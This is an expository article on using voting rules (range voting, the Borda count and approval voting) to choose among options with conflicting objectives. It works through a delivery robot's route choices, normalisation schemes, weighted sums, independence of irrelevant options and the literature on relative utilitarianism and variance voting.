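# Voting rules for choosing among options with conflicting objectives: range voting, Borda count and approval voting

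## The problem: choosing one option when objectives conflict

A voting rule takes several voters' opinions of several candidates and returns a winner. The voters don't have to be people. An engineer choosing one design out of a dozen may judge them by cost, weight and safety, and each of these standards ranks the designs much as a voter ranks candidates. The engineer can apply a voting rule to those rankings, or to the figures behind them, and build the winning design. Range voting, the Borda count and approval voting can all be used this way. They are attractive because nobody has to decide by hand how much one standard counts against another.

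Options are the things to choose among, such as plans, designs, policies or AI models. Objectives are the standards that apply to every option, and in practice they usually conflict. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a water reservoir whose operators want a lot of electricity, enough water for irrigation and little risk of flooding. Another of its examples is a trip across town, where the car may be faster and more comfortable than the subway, but it costs more and, in a city prone to traffic jams, is less reliable.

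### Five routes and a Pareto front

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a door by five routes, and its operator wants to minimize travel time, energy use, and distance traveled near obstacles.

| Route | Time (seconds) | Energy (kilojoules) | Close to obstacles (metres) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 105 | 100 |
| B | 138 | 190 | 0 |
| C | 140 | 145 | 40 |
| D | 190 | 100 | 90 |
| E | 200 | 200 | 10 |

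Route A is the fastest but runs close to obstacles for 100 metres. Route B stays clear of them and uses 190 kilojoules. Route D uses the least energy, though only 5 kilojoules less than A, and takes almost twice as long.

The operator can rule out route E immediately. B is faster (138 seconds against 200), uses less energy (190 against 200) and travels less distance near obstacles (0 metres against 10), so it is better however the operator weighs these objectives. An option is dominated when another option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, so B dominates E. No other route dominates E, because A, C and D all travel more than 10 metres near obstacles. If the robot's map had not contained B, E would have remained a candidate.

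None of the other four options is dominated. A takes the least time, D uses the least energy and B has the fewest metres near obstacles, so no option dominates any of these three. C is not the best on any objective, but only A and B are faster, and each is worse than C on another objective. A runs close to obstacles for 100 metres against C's 40, and B uses 190 kilojoules against C's 145. These four options form the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option dominates.

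The robot can drive only one route, but a front lists several defensible compromises. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (Frommann, 2026) points out that the front does not pick one of them. The front may not shorten the list by much either, since with a dozen objectives almost every option is best, or nearly best, at something. *VBMO* (Korpan, 2023), a paper on route planning by vote, cites earlier results that the share of non-dominated options approaches one as the number of objectives grows.

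### Weighted sums and the trouble with weights

The usual way to finish the job is a weighted sum. Someone chooses a number for each objective, multiplies each option's value by it, and adds:

$$S(x) = w_1 f_1(x) + w_2 f_2(x) + \dots + w_m f_m(x)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the value of option $x$ on objective $i$, where lower is better, and $w_i$ is the nonnegative weight of that objective. The option with the lowest total wins. The weights convert different units, such as seconds and kilojoules, to a common scale, and a good enough value on one objective can always make up for a bad value on another.

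If all the weights are positive, the winner is never dominated, because an option that dominated it would have a lower total and win instead. But some undominated options cannot win under any weights. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) notes that in many applications no combination of weights recovers certain parts of the Pareto front. An option on the front that no weighted sum ranks first is called unsupported. Frommann built a two-objective front that bulges toward worse values on both objectives, tried 99 weightings on it, and got only the two extreme ends, never a compromise.

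Most complaints about weighted sums concern how the weights are chosen. For example, suppose the robot scores its routes with weights of 1 per second, 1 per kilojoule and 1.2 per metre near obstacles. Route A has the lowest total at 325, followed by B at 328 and C at 333, with D and E far behind, so the robot chooses A. If the weight per metre rises to 1.25, A's total rises to 330 while B's stays at 328, so the robot chooses B. The obstacle objective's share of the total weight has risen only from 37.5% to 38.5%, but the robot has switched from the route with the most exposure to obstacles to the route with none. Korpan likewise complains that, for planners in general, small changes in the weights can produce dramatically different plans, and that tuning the weights takes an expert who knows the relative importance of the objectives.

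Units make this worse. If the weights are again 1, 1 and 1.2 but battery use is measured in watt-hours (3.6 kilojoules each), A totals about 249 and B about 191, so B wins although no route has changed. A careful engineer would rescale the weight to match, because a weight has no meaning apart from the scale of the thing it multiplies. Frommann adds that the effect of a weight also depends on the shape of the front, which the person setting the weight often does not know. Normalisation removes the units by rescaling each objective's values, for example so that the best option gets 1 and the worst 0. The weight then refers to the gap between the best and worst options on the list, which is hardly a more familiar quantity.

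Few operators could say how many seconds of delay they would accept to avoid one metre of travel near an obstacle, but many could look at A and B and judge whether staying clear of obstacles justifies an extra 38 seconds and 85 kilojoules. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) notes that setting weights means weighing hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. Sometimes the information needed to set the weights does not exist yet. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) separates cases where the user's preferences are still uncertain at the time of planning, are never stated explicitly, or are known exactly. There is enough information to fix a formula in advance only when the preferences are known exactly.

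In practice, engineers guess at the weights, run the system, and adjust them until the behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues call this a "semi-blind manual process". An engineer who wants to double a power plant's output can't simply double the weight on output, because the relation between weights and results may not be linear. The engineer also ends up making decisions that belong to others. A government should decide how much flood risk to accept for how much electricity, but the engineer settles it while tuning a reward. Acceptable behaviour may also be well short of good, as in Hayes and colleagues' example of a controller for a wet clutch, which has to engage both quickly and smoothly. A first study combined both aims into a single reward and got acceptable results, but a later study tried several ways of combining them and found better controllers.

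These objections apply more to guessed weights than to weights in general. A firm that knows how much money a second of delay and a kilojoule of charge cost it should add up those costs. Hayes and colleagues accept this for a traveller who can state the trade-offs as a linear formula. Voting rules are for people who can't state the trade-offs that way, or who don't want to be responsible for setting them.

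### Objectives in place of voters

Social choice theory studies how to combine individuals' preferences into a collective choice. In 1986 the economist Kenneth Arrow, one of its founders, and Hervé Raynaud applied it to industrial decisions in *Social Choice and Multicriterion Decision-Making*, which asks how to rank a large number of alternatives by criteria that may be "conflicting or incommensurable". In *Social Choice Theory and Multicriteria Decision Aiding*, Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny turn statements about elections into statements about decisions with several objectives by replacing "candidate" with "action" and "voter" with "criterion". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Kenneth May had already used this idea in 1954 to explain why a single person's preferences sometimes run in a circle. The person may be choosing, from each pair, the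 option that is better by more criteria.

The United Nations Industrial Development Organization publishes an index of countries' industrial competitiveness, which combines eight indicators by a formula. Subochev and Zakhlebin (2014), in *Alternative versions of the global competitive industrial performance ranking*, object that the formula and its weights need a justification, which is very hard to give when nobody can observe "competitiveness" directly and check the result. So they treated the indicators as "virtual voters". Each indicator ranks the countries, and one country beats another if it ranks higher in a majority of the votes. They still weighted the indicators, though coarsely. The official formula treats four of them as twice as important as the other four, so to stay close to it they gave the first four two votes each.

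Objectives differ from voters in an election, and some of the differences help. A voter in a Borda election can hurt a rival's chances by dishonestly ranking them last. When critics raised this against Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the rule in the eighteenth century, he is said to have answered that his scheme was for honest people. Objectives have no interests of their own, so ranking options by measured energy use involves no such dishonesty. The philosopher Susan Hurley made the related point that a moral criterion, unlike a person, cannot change its mind about the options. But the people who choose the objectives can still tilt the result. Someone who wants the fast route can add distance travelled as a fourth objective next to time, which gives speed close to two votes.

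That trick works only because the votes count equally, which is where the analogy between voters and objectives is weakest. Unlike citizens, objectives have no claim to an equal say, and an operator may reasonably care far more about collisions than about the battery. Bouyssou and colleagues therefore drop the requirement that all voters count equally when the criteria differ in importance. They also point out that there is a decision maker, who has no counterpart in an election and may already have views about whole options. The robot's operator might be sure that B is better than D and hesitate only between A and C. A method can use such judgements, for instance to set its parameters.

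### Scores, rankings, and pass or fail

Voting rules differ first in which information they use from the table. The scores in the time column show that A is 38 seconds faster than B, while B is only 2 seconds faster than C. A ranking keeps only the order A, B, C, D, E, so the two gaps look the same. If the operator sets a deadline of 150 seconds and records only whether each option meets it, A, B and C pass, D and E fail, and the order within each group is lost.

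Each kind of information has its rule:

- Range voting uses scores: it adds up each option's normalised scores and takes the highest total.
- The Borda count uses rankings: on each objective an option gets one point for every option it beats, and the highest total wins.
- Approval voting uses pass or fail: it counts the objectives on which an option passes a threshold and takes the highest count.

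An approval threshold adds information, so scores, rankings and approvals are not simply one measurement at three levels of coarseness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* observes that one cannot derive a voter's approvals from the voter's ranking, or the ranking from the approvals. For example, a ranking of the routes by time doesn't show which of them are fast enough.

Scores carry more information than rankings, but adding them up assumes that a step on one objective is comparable with a step on another. Arrow rejected this assumption for people. He thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so he allowed only rankings in his theory. His objection is weaker for objectives because, as Bouyssou and colleagues note, a decision maker can sometimes compare a difference on one criterion with a difference on another. The choice of information can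 change which option wins. In Korpan's table of six plans and six objectives, range voting, the Borda count and a variant of approval voting each select a different plan.

### Two ideas from voting theory

When rules disagree, people need some standard to judge them by, and two standards come up constantly.

The first is the Condorcet winner, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's contemporary and opponent. It is an option that, compared with each other option in turn, wins on more objectives than it loses. There may not be one. Shvydun (2015), in *Normative properties of multi-criteria choice procedures and their superpositions*, gives an example with eight criteria and four options. Option b beats a by five criteria to three and c by six to two, but draws with d at four each, so there is no Condorcet winner. The comparisons can also run in a circle. If three objectives rank three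 options as x, y, z, then y, z, x, then z, x, y, then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by two to one. Circles also occur in larger tables. Subochev and Zakhlebin counted 638 three-country circles in their competitiveness data.

The second standard, independence of irrelevant options, requires that the order of two options not depend on which other options are present. If a rule ranks A above B, it should not reverse them when E, a route that no sensible operator would choose, is deleted. Arrow's impossibility theorem uses a slightly different condition. It keeps the list of options fixed but lets the ballots change, and it requires that the collective order of two options stay the same as long as every voter's order of those two does. Arrow illustrated his condition with a candidate who dies after the polls close, but this example fits the first version better, and scholars have argued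 about it ever since.

For objectives, the first version matters more in practice. An election normally starts from a settled list of candidates, but Bouyssou and colleagues point out that in decision problems the list usually comes out of the modelling and can change along the way. The robot's five routes are the ones its search returned, and a slightly longer search might return a sixth.

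## Range voting: adding normalised scores

Range voting requires scores on a common scale, so measurements in different units, such as seconds, kilojoules and metres, must be converted first. Most problems with the rule come from this conversion.

The usual conversion gives 1 to the best option on each objective and 0 to the worst, and places the rest in proportion between them. Where lower values are better, the score of option $x$ on objective $i$ is

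$$s_i(x) = \frac{M_i - f_i(x)}{M_i - m_i}$$

where $m_i$ is the lowest value on the list and $M_i$ the highest. Route B takes 138 seconds, the fastest route 100 and the slowest 200, so B scores (200 − 138)/100 = 0.62 on time. If every option ties on an objective, the formula divides by zero, and the operator can drop that objective because it does not separate the options.

| Route | Time | Energy | Obstacles | Total |
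| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.95 |
| B | 0.62 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.72 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.75 |
| D | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.20 |
| E | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A wins with 1.95, although it scores nothing on obstacles. C finishes second, just ahead of B.

### Where the weights went

Write $R_i = M_i - m_i$ for the range of objective $i$, and split the total into two parts:

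$$\sum_i s_i(x) = \sum_i \frac{M_i}{R_i} - \sum_i \frac{f_i(x)}{R_i}$$

The first part does not contain $x$, so it is the same for every option. The option with the highest total therefore has the lowest $\sum_i f_i(x)/R_i$, which is a weighted sum with weights $w_i = 1/R_i$. In the robot's table all three ranges happen to be 100, so a metre near obstacles counts as much as a second or a kilojoule. The raw figures add up to 305 for A, 325 for C and 328 for B, which ranks the options in the same order as the normalised totals, with gaps 100 times as large.

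Korpan describes VBMO, which offers range voting as one of its three rules, as a planner without hand-tuned weights. This is accurate, but the objectives still have weights, which depend on the options on the list. VBMO builds its list by finding the best plan for each objective separately, so adding an objective adds a plan. If the new plan is the worst so far on time or energy, it also lowers the weight of time or energy.

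Like any weighted sum with positive weights, range voting never picks a dominated option or an unsupported one. It does fix the problem with units. Measuring energy in watt-hours divides both the values and their range by 3.6, so the scores stay the same and A still wins. With hand-set weights, the same change of unit made B win.

### A sixth route that nobody would drive

Suppose the search runs a little longer and returns route F, which takes 600 seconds, uses 600 kilojoules and passes close to obstacles for 50 metres. Route C takes 140 seconds, uses 145 kilojoules and passes close to obstacles for 40 metres, so it dominates F and no sensible operator would choose F. But F is now the worst route on time and energy, so both ranges grow from 100 to 500 and both weights fall to a fifth of their previous values.

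| Route | Time | Energy | Obstacles | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 1.99 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 2.74 |
| C | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 2.43 |
| D | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.92 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.50 |
| F | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

B now wins with 2.74 against A's 1.99, and E rises to second place even though B dominates it. With a 600-second route in the set, 138 seconds scores almost as well as 100, while the obstacle scores are unchanged.

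A less extreme route than F would also have changed the winner from A to B. A saves 38 seconds and 85 kilojoules over B, or 123 units if each second and each kilojoule counts as one, but it spends 100 more metres near obstacles. A wins if a metre is worth less than 1.23 units, and B wins if it is worth more. Normalising over the five routes makes a metre worth 1 unit, and adding F raises this to 5. Adding a route that takes 224 seconds and uses 224 kilojoules would have been enough to make B win.

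Range voting in an election avoids this problem as long as voters keep the same scores. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, five voters grade three candidates from 0 to 4, and the averages are 2.6, 2.4 and 1.8. If the third candidate withdraws, the other two keep their averages and the same candidate wins. But if each voter then rescales their scores, giving 4 to the better of the remaining two and 0 to the other, the runner-up wins, because three of the five voters prefer that candidate. Normalising objectives by the options present rescales the scores in this way every time the list of options changes.

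With only two options, each objective gives a full point to the better one and nothing to the other, however small the difference. If the robot has only A and D to choose from, D wins by two points to one, because saving 5 kilojoules and 10 metres counts for twice as much as losing 90 seconds. Range voting also picks A over B and B over D, so the robot's pairwise choices form a cycle.

### Which options should set the scale

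An engineer who wants to keep adding scores could try to make the scale steadier by ignoring dominated options when setting it. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), a paper in welfare economics, proposes a measure that normalises each person's utility over the Pareto front instead of over all alternatives. For the robot, only A, B, C and D would then set the ranges, and A would win with 1.94 whether or not F was on the list. This stops F from affecting the result, but other unusual routes still could. A route that takes 600 seconds, uses 99 kilojoules and passes 50 metres of obstacles would beat D on energy by one kilojoule, so nothing would dominate it, and it would stretch the time range as F did. C would then win with 2.01 to A's 1.93.

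Scores can also be normalised by the best and worst values among all options seen so far. Bentley and Wakefield, in *Finding Acceptable Solutions in the Pareto-Optimal Range using Multiobjective Genetic Algorithms*, tested both this method and normalising by the best and worst values in the current population in evolutionary search. Using all options seen so far makes the scale steadier, because the extremes change less and less often as the search goes on, but it also makes the choice depend on history. A robot that once found F and threw it away would choose B from the original five routes, while a robot that never found F would choose A.

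The engineer can instead divide by the standard deviation, which measures how far the options typically lie from their average. A single extreme route can still change the winner, even though all the options affect the standard deviation. For the five routes, the standard deviations are 36.8 seconds, 41.5 kilojoules and 40.7 metres, and A wins. Adding F raises the first two to 169.7 seconds and 172.7 kilojoules, lowers the third to 37.2 metres, and makes B the winner. A metre near obstacles is worth 0.9 seconds without F and 4.6 seconds with it, about the same fivefold increase as with ranges.

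Fixed anchors are values chosen in advance, without looking at the list. The operator might score 60 seconds as 1 and 300 seconds as 0, use the same figures for kilojoules, and score obstacle distances from 1 at 0 metres to 0 at 120 metres. B then wins with 2.13, against 1.98 for C and 1.81 for A. F gets negative scores on time and energy, but this doesn't change the other routes' scores. If the operator sets the zero score for obstacles at 240 metres instead of 120, A wins with 2.23.

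| Source of the scale | Five routes | With F | After deleting F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Range of the options present | A | B | A |
| Range of the Pareto front | A | A | A |
| Range of all options seen so far | A | B | B |
| Standard deviation of the options present | A | B | A |
| Fixed anchors, obstacles from 0 to 120 metres | B | B | B |
| Fixed anchors, obstacles from 0 to 240 metres | A | A | A |

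Among these methods, only fixed anchors guarantee independence of irrelevant options. A scale calculated from the list of options can always shift when a suitable option is added, and the shift can reverse the order of existing options. For example, if a new option changes the rate at which seconds trade against metres from 1 to 5, then any two routes that trade them at a rate in between, and are otherwise alike, swap places. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on combining utility functions, states the broader result that no normalisation is independent of irrelevant alternatives if it respects the Pareto principle and lets no single function dictate. Fixed anchors avoid this problem by using information from outside the options. By setting the obstacle scale at 120 metres and the time scale at 240 seconds, the operator has in effect chosen a weight that makes avoiding one metre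 worth two seconds.

### Swing weights

Decision analysts, who help people choose by several criteria, ran into the same problem from the other side. They usually let the decision maker set weights and apply them to normalised scores, and they found that such a weight means nothing until one says which range it refers to. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives the example of a car buyer who puts 70% of the weight on price and 10% each on fuel economy, performance and style. The buyer is choosing among three cars:

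| Car | Price (dollars) | Miles per gallon | Performance (0–10) | Style (0–10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accord | 16,100 | 26 | 8 | 7 |
| Saturn | 16,000 | 23 | 5 | 5 |
| Cavalier | 15,900 | 22 | 5 | 4 |

The prices differ by only 200 dollars, but these three cars set the 0–10 scale, so the Cavalier gets 10 for price and the Accord gets 0. The Cavalier wins with 7.0 points to the Saturn's 4.1 and the Accord's 3.0, although price is the only criterion on which it beats either rival. A buyer who says price matters most is unlikely to be thinking of a 200-dollar difference on a 16,000-dollar car.

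The standard remedy is a swing weight, which measures how much the decision maker cares about going from the worst value on the list to the best. The robot's operator would imagine a route with the worst value on every objective, at 200 seconds, 200 kilojoules and 100 metres, and decide which one they would most want to improve to the best value. That improvement gets, say, 100 points, and the operator rates the other two relative to it. Plain range voting assumes that these ratings are always equal, whichever routes are on the list.

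Adding F makes the swings in time and energy five times as large, with time now ranging from 600 seconds down to 100. If the operator thought the original three swings equally valuable and values each second and kilojoule as before, the new weights should be 5, 5 and 1. With those weights, A beats B again, by 9.95 to 9.72. Swing weights therefore restore independence, but somebody has to reset them each time the ranges change. For linear scales, Monat multiplies each old weight by the new range divided by the old one, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

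People are bad at making this correction. Fischer (1995) compared three ways of eliciting weights in two experiments and found that people's weights hardly responded to an attribute's range when they rated its importance directly. Monat collected results on an index where 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none. In Fischer's work, direct ratings scored 0.12, swing weights 0.62, and explicit trade-offs between 0.63 and 0.78. Even an adjustment of 0.62 can be too small. With Monat's weights for that level, the car buyer still chooses the Cavalier, which scores 5.07 points to the Accord's 4.94, whereas the Accord wins easily with full adjustment. Range voting with equal weights makes no adjustment.

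Analysts get this wrong too. Parnell and Trainor (2009), who teach a method for assessing swing weights, report that many analysts who don't know the mathematical theory set weights by importance alone. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) lists twelve frequent errors in stating how much of one objective would make up for a loss on another.

Monat proposes accommodating the habit. People seem to have a stable sense of how much price matters in general, so the scale should be stable too, with its ends at the best and worst values the decision maker has experienced or can imagine. Suppose three televisions cost 5,050, 5,075 and 5,200 dollars. A scale running from the lowest to the highest of these prices gives them 10, 8.3 and 0. A scale anchored at 4,000 and 6,000 dollars gives them about 4.8, 4.6 and 4.0, which is much closer to how a shopper would see them. Other analysts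 whom Monat cites have taken their anchors from legal limits, customers' constraints, or levels judged "good" and "neutral".

This only works if the anchors are comparable across objectives. A buyer who sets the price anchors at 10,000 and 60,000 dollars but the style anchors only at plain and handsome has set an exchange rate between money and looks, perhaps without noticing. Still, anchors chosen in advance are easier to inspect and argue about than extremes that depend on which options happen to be listed.

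### The case for equal ranges

Giving every objective the same range has a serious defence in welfare economics, where the rule is called relative utilitarianism. A person's utility function has no natural unit, so adding several people's utilities requires choosing a scale for each. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if individuals and society all rank lotteries consistently, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, but his theorem does not determine the weights.

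*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) filled the gap. It weakens Arrow's axioms, chiefly by letting social preferences depend on how strongly people prefer one option to another, which Arrow's independence condition forbids. The only rule that satisfies the weakened axioms is to scale each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and add them. Dhillon and Mertens argue that evidence about the strength of a preference has to come from comparisons with further alternatives. If so, those alternatives are relevant, Arrow's condition has to be dropped, and the trouble with route F is not a defect.

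Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, reach the same rule more simply. They imagine a planner whose choices reveal an exchange rate between any two people: how much of one person's chance of getting their best outcome instead of their worst the planner would give up to improve the other person's chance. They then impose three axioms on these rates:

- The rate between two people depends only on those two people's preferences.
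- It stays the same if people change their minds only about redundant options, which everyone regards as equivalent to some lottery over the rest.
- The planner treats everyone alike.

Together the axioms imply that every exchange rate equals one, which is relative utilitarianism. Relative utilitarianism has also been derived in several other ways. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) derives equal ranges for people who also disagree about probabilities, and *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) adds a new axiomatisation to half a dozen earlier ones.

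The third axiom carries over least well to objectives, which, unlike people, have no claim to equal treatment. A related argument for normalising carries over better. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out that normalising stops one agent from overshadowing the others by reporting enormous utilities. Similarly, it stops anyone from giving energy more weight by measuring it in a small unit such as joules.

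The second axiom is much weaker than Arrow's independence and does not protect against F, since no lottery over the other five routes is as slow as 600 seconds. The proof also requires at least three agents and more than six times as many options as agents, so three objectives would require at least 19 routes. Börgers and Choo do not recommend the rule. They say their axioms describe what a planner's choices might reveal, and that the axioms' moral appeal is irrelevant to their purpose.

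Dhillon and Mertens's opening argument has force when the options are the only evidence about how much a difference matters. This is often true of preferences but less often true of times, which already have a unit, the second. An operator who knows what a late delivery costs can judge a 38-second delay without knowing about F.

### The case for equal variance

Philosophers meet the same problem when they ask what to do under moral uncertainty. Someone may give credence to both utilitarianism and a theory that forbids lying absolutely, and each theory has its own scale for the value of actions. Ted Lockhart proposed treating each theory's best available action as equally good and each theory's worst as equally bad, which is range voting with credences as additional weights. Amartya Sen had already called the 0–1 scale arbitrary for people's utilities, since one could just as well set each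 person's worst option to 0 and make everyone's utilities add up to the same total. Andrew Sepielli asked why Lockhart did not equalise the mean and the maximum instead.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, reply that some choices of normalisation are less arbitrary than others, because theories with equal credence should have equal influence. Sen's and Sepielli's alternatives do not meet this standard. If one theory rates most options as good and a few as terrible, and another reverses those ratings, both alternatives give one theory more influence than the other.

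They object that equal ranges favour theories which sort everything into two categories. They imagine Sophie, who has 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying. A murderer is at the door and a lie would save her family. With equal ranges, a lie is as bad on the one theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the other, so Sophie must tell the truth, even if her credence in the ban were 0.000001%. The same problem can arise with objectives. A yes-or-no objective, such as whether a route crosses a road, puts a full point between every pass and every fail, while an objective with one extreme value gives the ordinary options nearly equal scores.

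The authors therefore prefer to equalise variance, the square of the standard deviation, and give two arguments for doing so. The first treats a theory's values for $n$ options as a point in $n$-dimensional space. Theories that value all options equally lie on a line and have no influence on the choice, so a theory's distance from that line measures its influence. Ordinary straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation. If distance is instead the largest gap on any single option, theories at equal distance have equal range. The authors concede that straight-line distance is not obviously the right measure.

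The second argument is based on voting power, which here means how much a small increase in credence in a theory would improve the decision by that theory's standards, before anything is known about the other credences. Equal variance makes this improvement the same for every theory. If one counts only the chance of changing the decision, not how much the change matters, the argument supports a different measure, the average gap between two options. *Interval-Scale Theories and Variance Voting*, a chapter of the book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), calls the resulting rule variance voting and defends it against both Lockhart's proposal and the Borda count. In a footnote, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that the method might also combine incommensurable goods, such as welfare and the environment in a decision about a development programme.

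For the robot, variance did no better than range when F was added, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would expect. They reject any version that normalises within one decision, because every such version can produce cycles like the one among A, B and D. Such a version also has to treat each decision as equally important to every theory, although telling a lie may matter a great deal to a Kantian and little to a utilitarian. They want the variance taken over all the decisions the person might face, weighted by how likely each was at the outset. They admit that this is hard to use, and defend it as a standard of correctness rather than a procedure. An engineer may find it easier to use than a philosopher would, since a robot's log of ten thousand trips gives a fair idea of how much routes usually differ, and the figures calculated from it can then be kept as fixed anchors.

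A collaborator on the project was less optimistic. The post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* says that the work failed in a sense, because the group had set out to find a principled way to normalise each function by itself.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, raises another objection to variance normalisation. Adding a duplicate of an option can change the variance, even though the duplicate gives no reason to choose differently. For the robot's routes, variance normalisation ranks C second and B third, but listing E twice puts B narrowly ahead of C. Range normalisation avoids this problem because a duplicate never changes the range.

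Gustafsson's main objection applies to both equal ranges and equal variance, because the two coincide when there are only two options. In his example, a person divides their credence equally between two theories and expects news that will slightly favour one of them. Either way, they will then choose between an option worth 5 to the favoured theory and 1 to the other, and an option worth 4 to both. The other theory has three units at stake and the favoured theory only one, but normalising makes these stakes equal, so the person follows the favoured theory. Before the news arrives, that plan has a lower expected value according to both theories than always taking the 4.

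The same thing can happen to a robot even when there is no uncertainty. Suppose it makes three trips and chooses between two routes each time. On the first trip, one route saves 10 seconds and 10 kilojoules but adds 30 metres near obstacles. On the second, one route saves 10 seconds and 10 metres but adds 30 kilojoules. On the third, one route saves 10 kilojoules and 10 metres but adds 30 seconds. Under range voting, the robot takes that route each time, by two points to one. Over the three trips it spends 10 more seconds and 10 more kilojoules, and drives 10 more metres near obstacles, than if it had taken the other route each time. With fixed weights of one per second, kilojoule and metre, it would have taken those other routes. With any fixed positive weights, its total would never be worse on all three objectives than the total for another sequence of routes.

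## Borda count: adding ranks

The Borda count uses only the order of the options on each objective. An option gets one point for every option it beats, so the fastest of five routes gets 4 points for travel time, the next gets 3, and the slowest gets none.

| Route | Time | Energy | Obstacles | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
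| D | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

B wins with 8 points to A's 7, whereas range voting chose A from the same list. Energy accounts for most of the change. B uses 85 kilojoules more than A, which puts it 0.85 behind A under range voting, where the largest possible gap on one objective is 1. Under the Borda count, B is only two points behind A on energy, out of a possible four, because only C lies between the two routes.

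Some authors add the ranks instead, counting 1 for the best, and choose the option with the lowest total. This gives the same winner, because an option's rank and its points on an objective always add up to the number of options. *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation* (Corne and Knowles, 2007) calls this version average ranking. The winner is never dominated, because an option that dominated it would score at least as well on every objective and better on at least one, so its total would be better.

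### Ties and pairwise margins

When options tie on an objective, each usually gets half a point for every option it ties with. This is equivalent to giving each tied option the mean of the ranks they occupy, as Bouyssou and colleagues do.

How ties are scored can decide the result. Suppose the operator adds a fourth objective, staying off roads, and only route B crosses one. If ties score nothing, the other four routes get one point each for beating B, and A and B tie at 8. If ties score half a point, the other four get 2.5 points each, so A wins with 9.5 and B, still on 8, falls behind C and D at 8.5. With half points, a yes-or-no objective always puts $n/2$ points between an option that passes and one that fails, where $n$ is the number of options, however many of them pass.

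Half points also make the Borda count equivalent to a tally of head-to-head contests. Define the margin of $x$ over $y$ as the number of objectives on which $x$ is better minus the number on which it is worse. Suppose that on objective $i$, option $x$ beats $b_i$ options and ties with $t_i$. It loses to the remaining $n-1-b_i-t_i$, so its wins minus its losses are

$$b_i - (n-1-b_i-t_i) = 2\left(b_i + \tfrac{1}{2}t_i\right) - (n-1)$$

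The expression in brackets is the option's Borda score on that objective. Adding over all $m$ objectives gives

$$\sum_{y \neq x} \text{margin}(x,y) = 2B(x) - m(n-1)$$

where $B(x)$ is the Borda total. The last term is the same for every option, so total margins and Borda totals put the options in the same order. Corne and Knowles prove this to show that average ranking and a separately published method, "winning score", order the options identically.

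The total margins for the robot's routes are 4 for B, 2 for A, 0 for C and D, and −6 for E. A beats B, C and E by two objectives to one each and loses to D by two to one. B loses to A by two to one, beats C and D by two to one each, and beats E by three to none. B finishes ahead of A overall, despite losing to it directly, because B beats E, the worst route, by a larger margin than A does.

### What ranks leave out

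Ranking discards the size of every difference, but the result then stays the same under any rescaling that keeps the order, including a change of units. Range voting guarantees this only when the rescaling is linear, like a change from kilojoules to watt-hours. If the operator decides that the risk of collision grows with the square of the distance near obstacles and scores squared metres instead, C's obstacle score rises from 0.60 to 0.84, and range voting switches from A to C, which wins by 1.99 to 1.95. The Borda count still chooses B. An operator who knows that more metres mean more risk, but not how much more, has good reason to prefer ranks.

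Extreme values also have less influence under the Borda count. Adding route F, which takes 600 seconds and uses 600 kilojoules, made range voting switch from A to B, but B wins the Borda count with or without F. With F included, B has 11 points, A and C have 9 each, D has 8, E has 6 and F has 2. These totals would be the same if F took 6,000 seconds.

Small differences, however, can matter more than they should. If B took 141 seconds instead of 138, its time score under range voting would fall from 0.62 to 0.59. Under the Borda count, B would drop behind C in the time ranking and lose a point to it, leaving A, B and C tied at 7.

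### Counting the options in between

The Borda count uses the number of options ranked between two others, instead of hand-set weights, to determine how much a lead on one objective is worth against a lead on another. Without ties, one option's lead over another on an objective is worth one point plus one for each option between them.

A ranks one place above B on time and two places above B on energy, where C lies between them, so A gains 3 points over B. On obstacles, B ranks four places above A, with E, C and D between them, so B gains 4 points and wins by 1. If the operator deletes E, B's lead on obstacles shrinks to 3 points, and A and B tie at 5. Deleting E changes the result even though B dominates E and nobody would drive that route. The Borda count therefore violates independence of irrelevant options, as range voting does.

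Bouyssou and colleagues give an example with four candidates and three voters. Two voters rank the candidates b, a, c, d, and the third ranks them a, c, d, b. Candidate a would win with 7 points to b's 6, while c would get 4 and d would get 1. But if c and d withdraw just before the election because they are almost sure to lose, b beats a by two votes to one. No voter has changed their mind about a and b, but the third voter now ranks a only one place above b instead of three.

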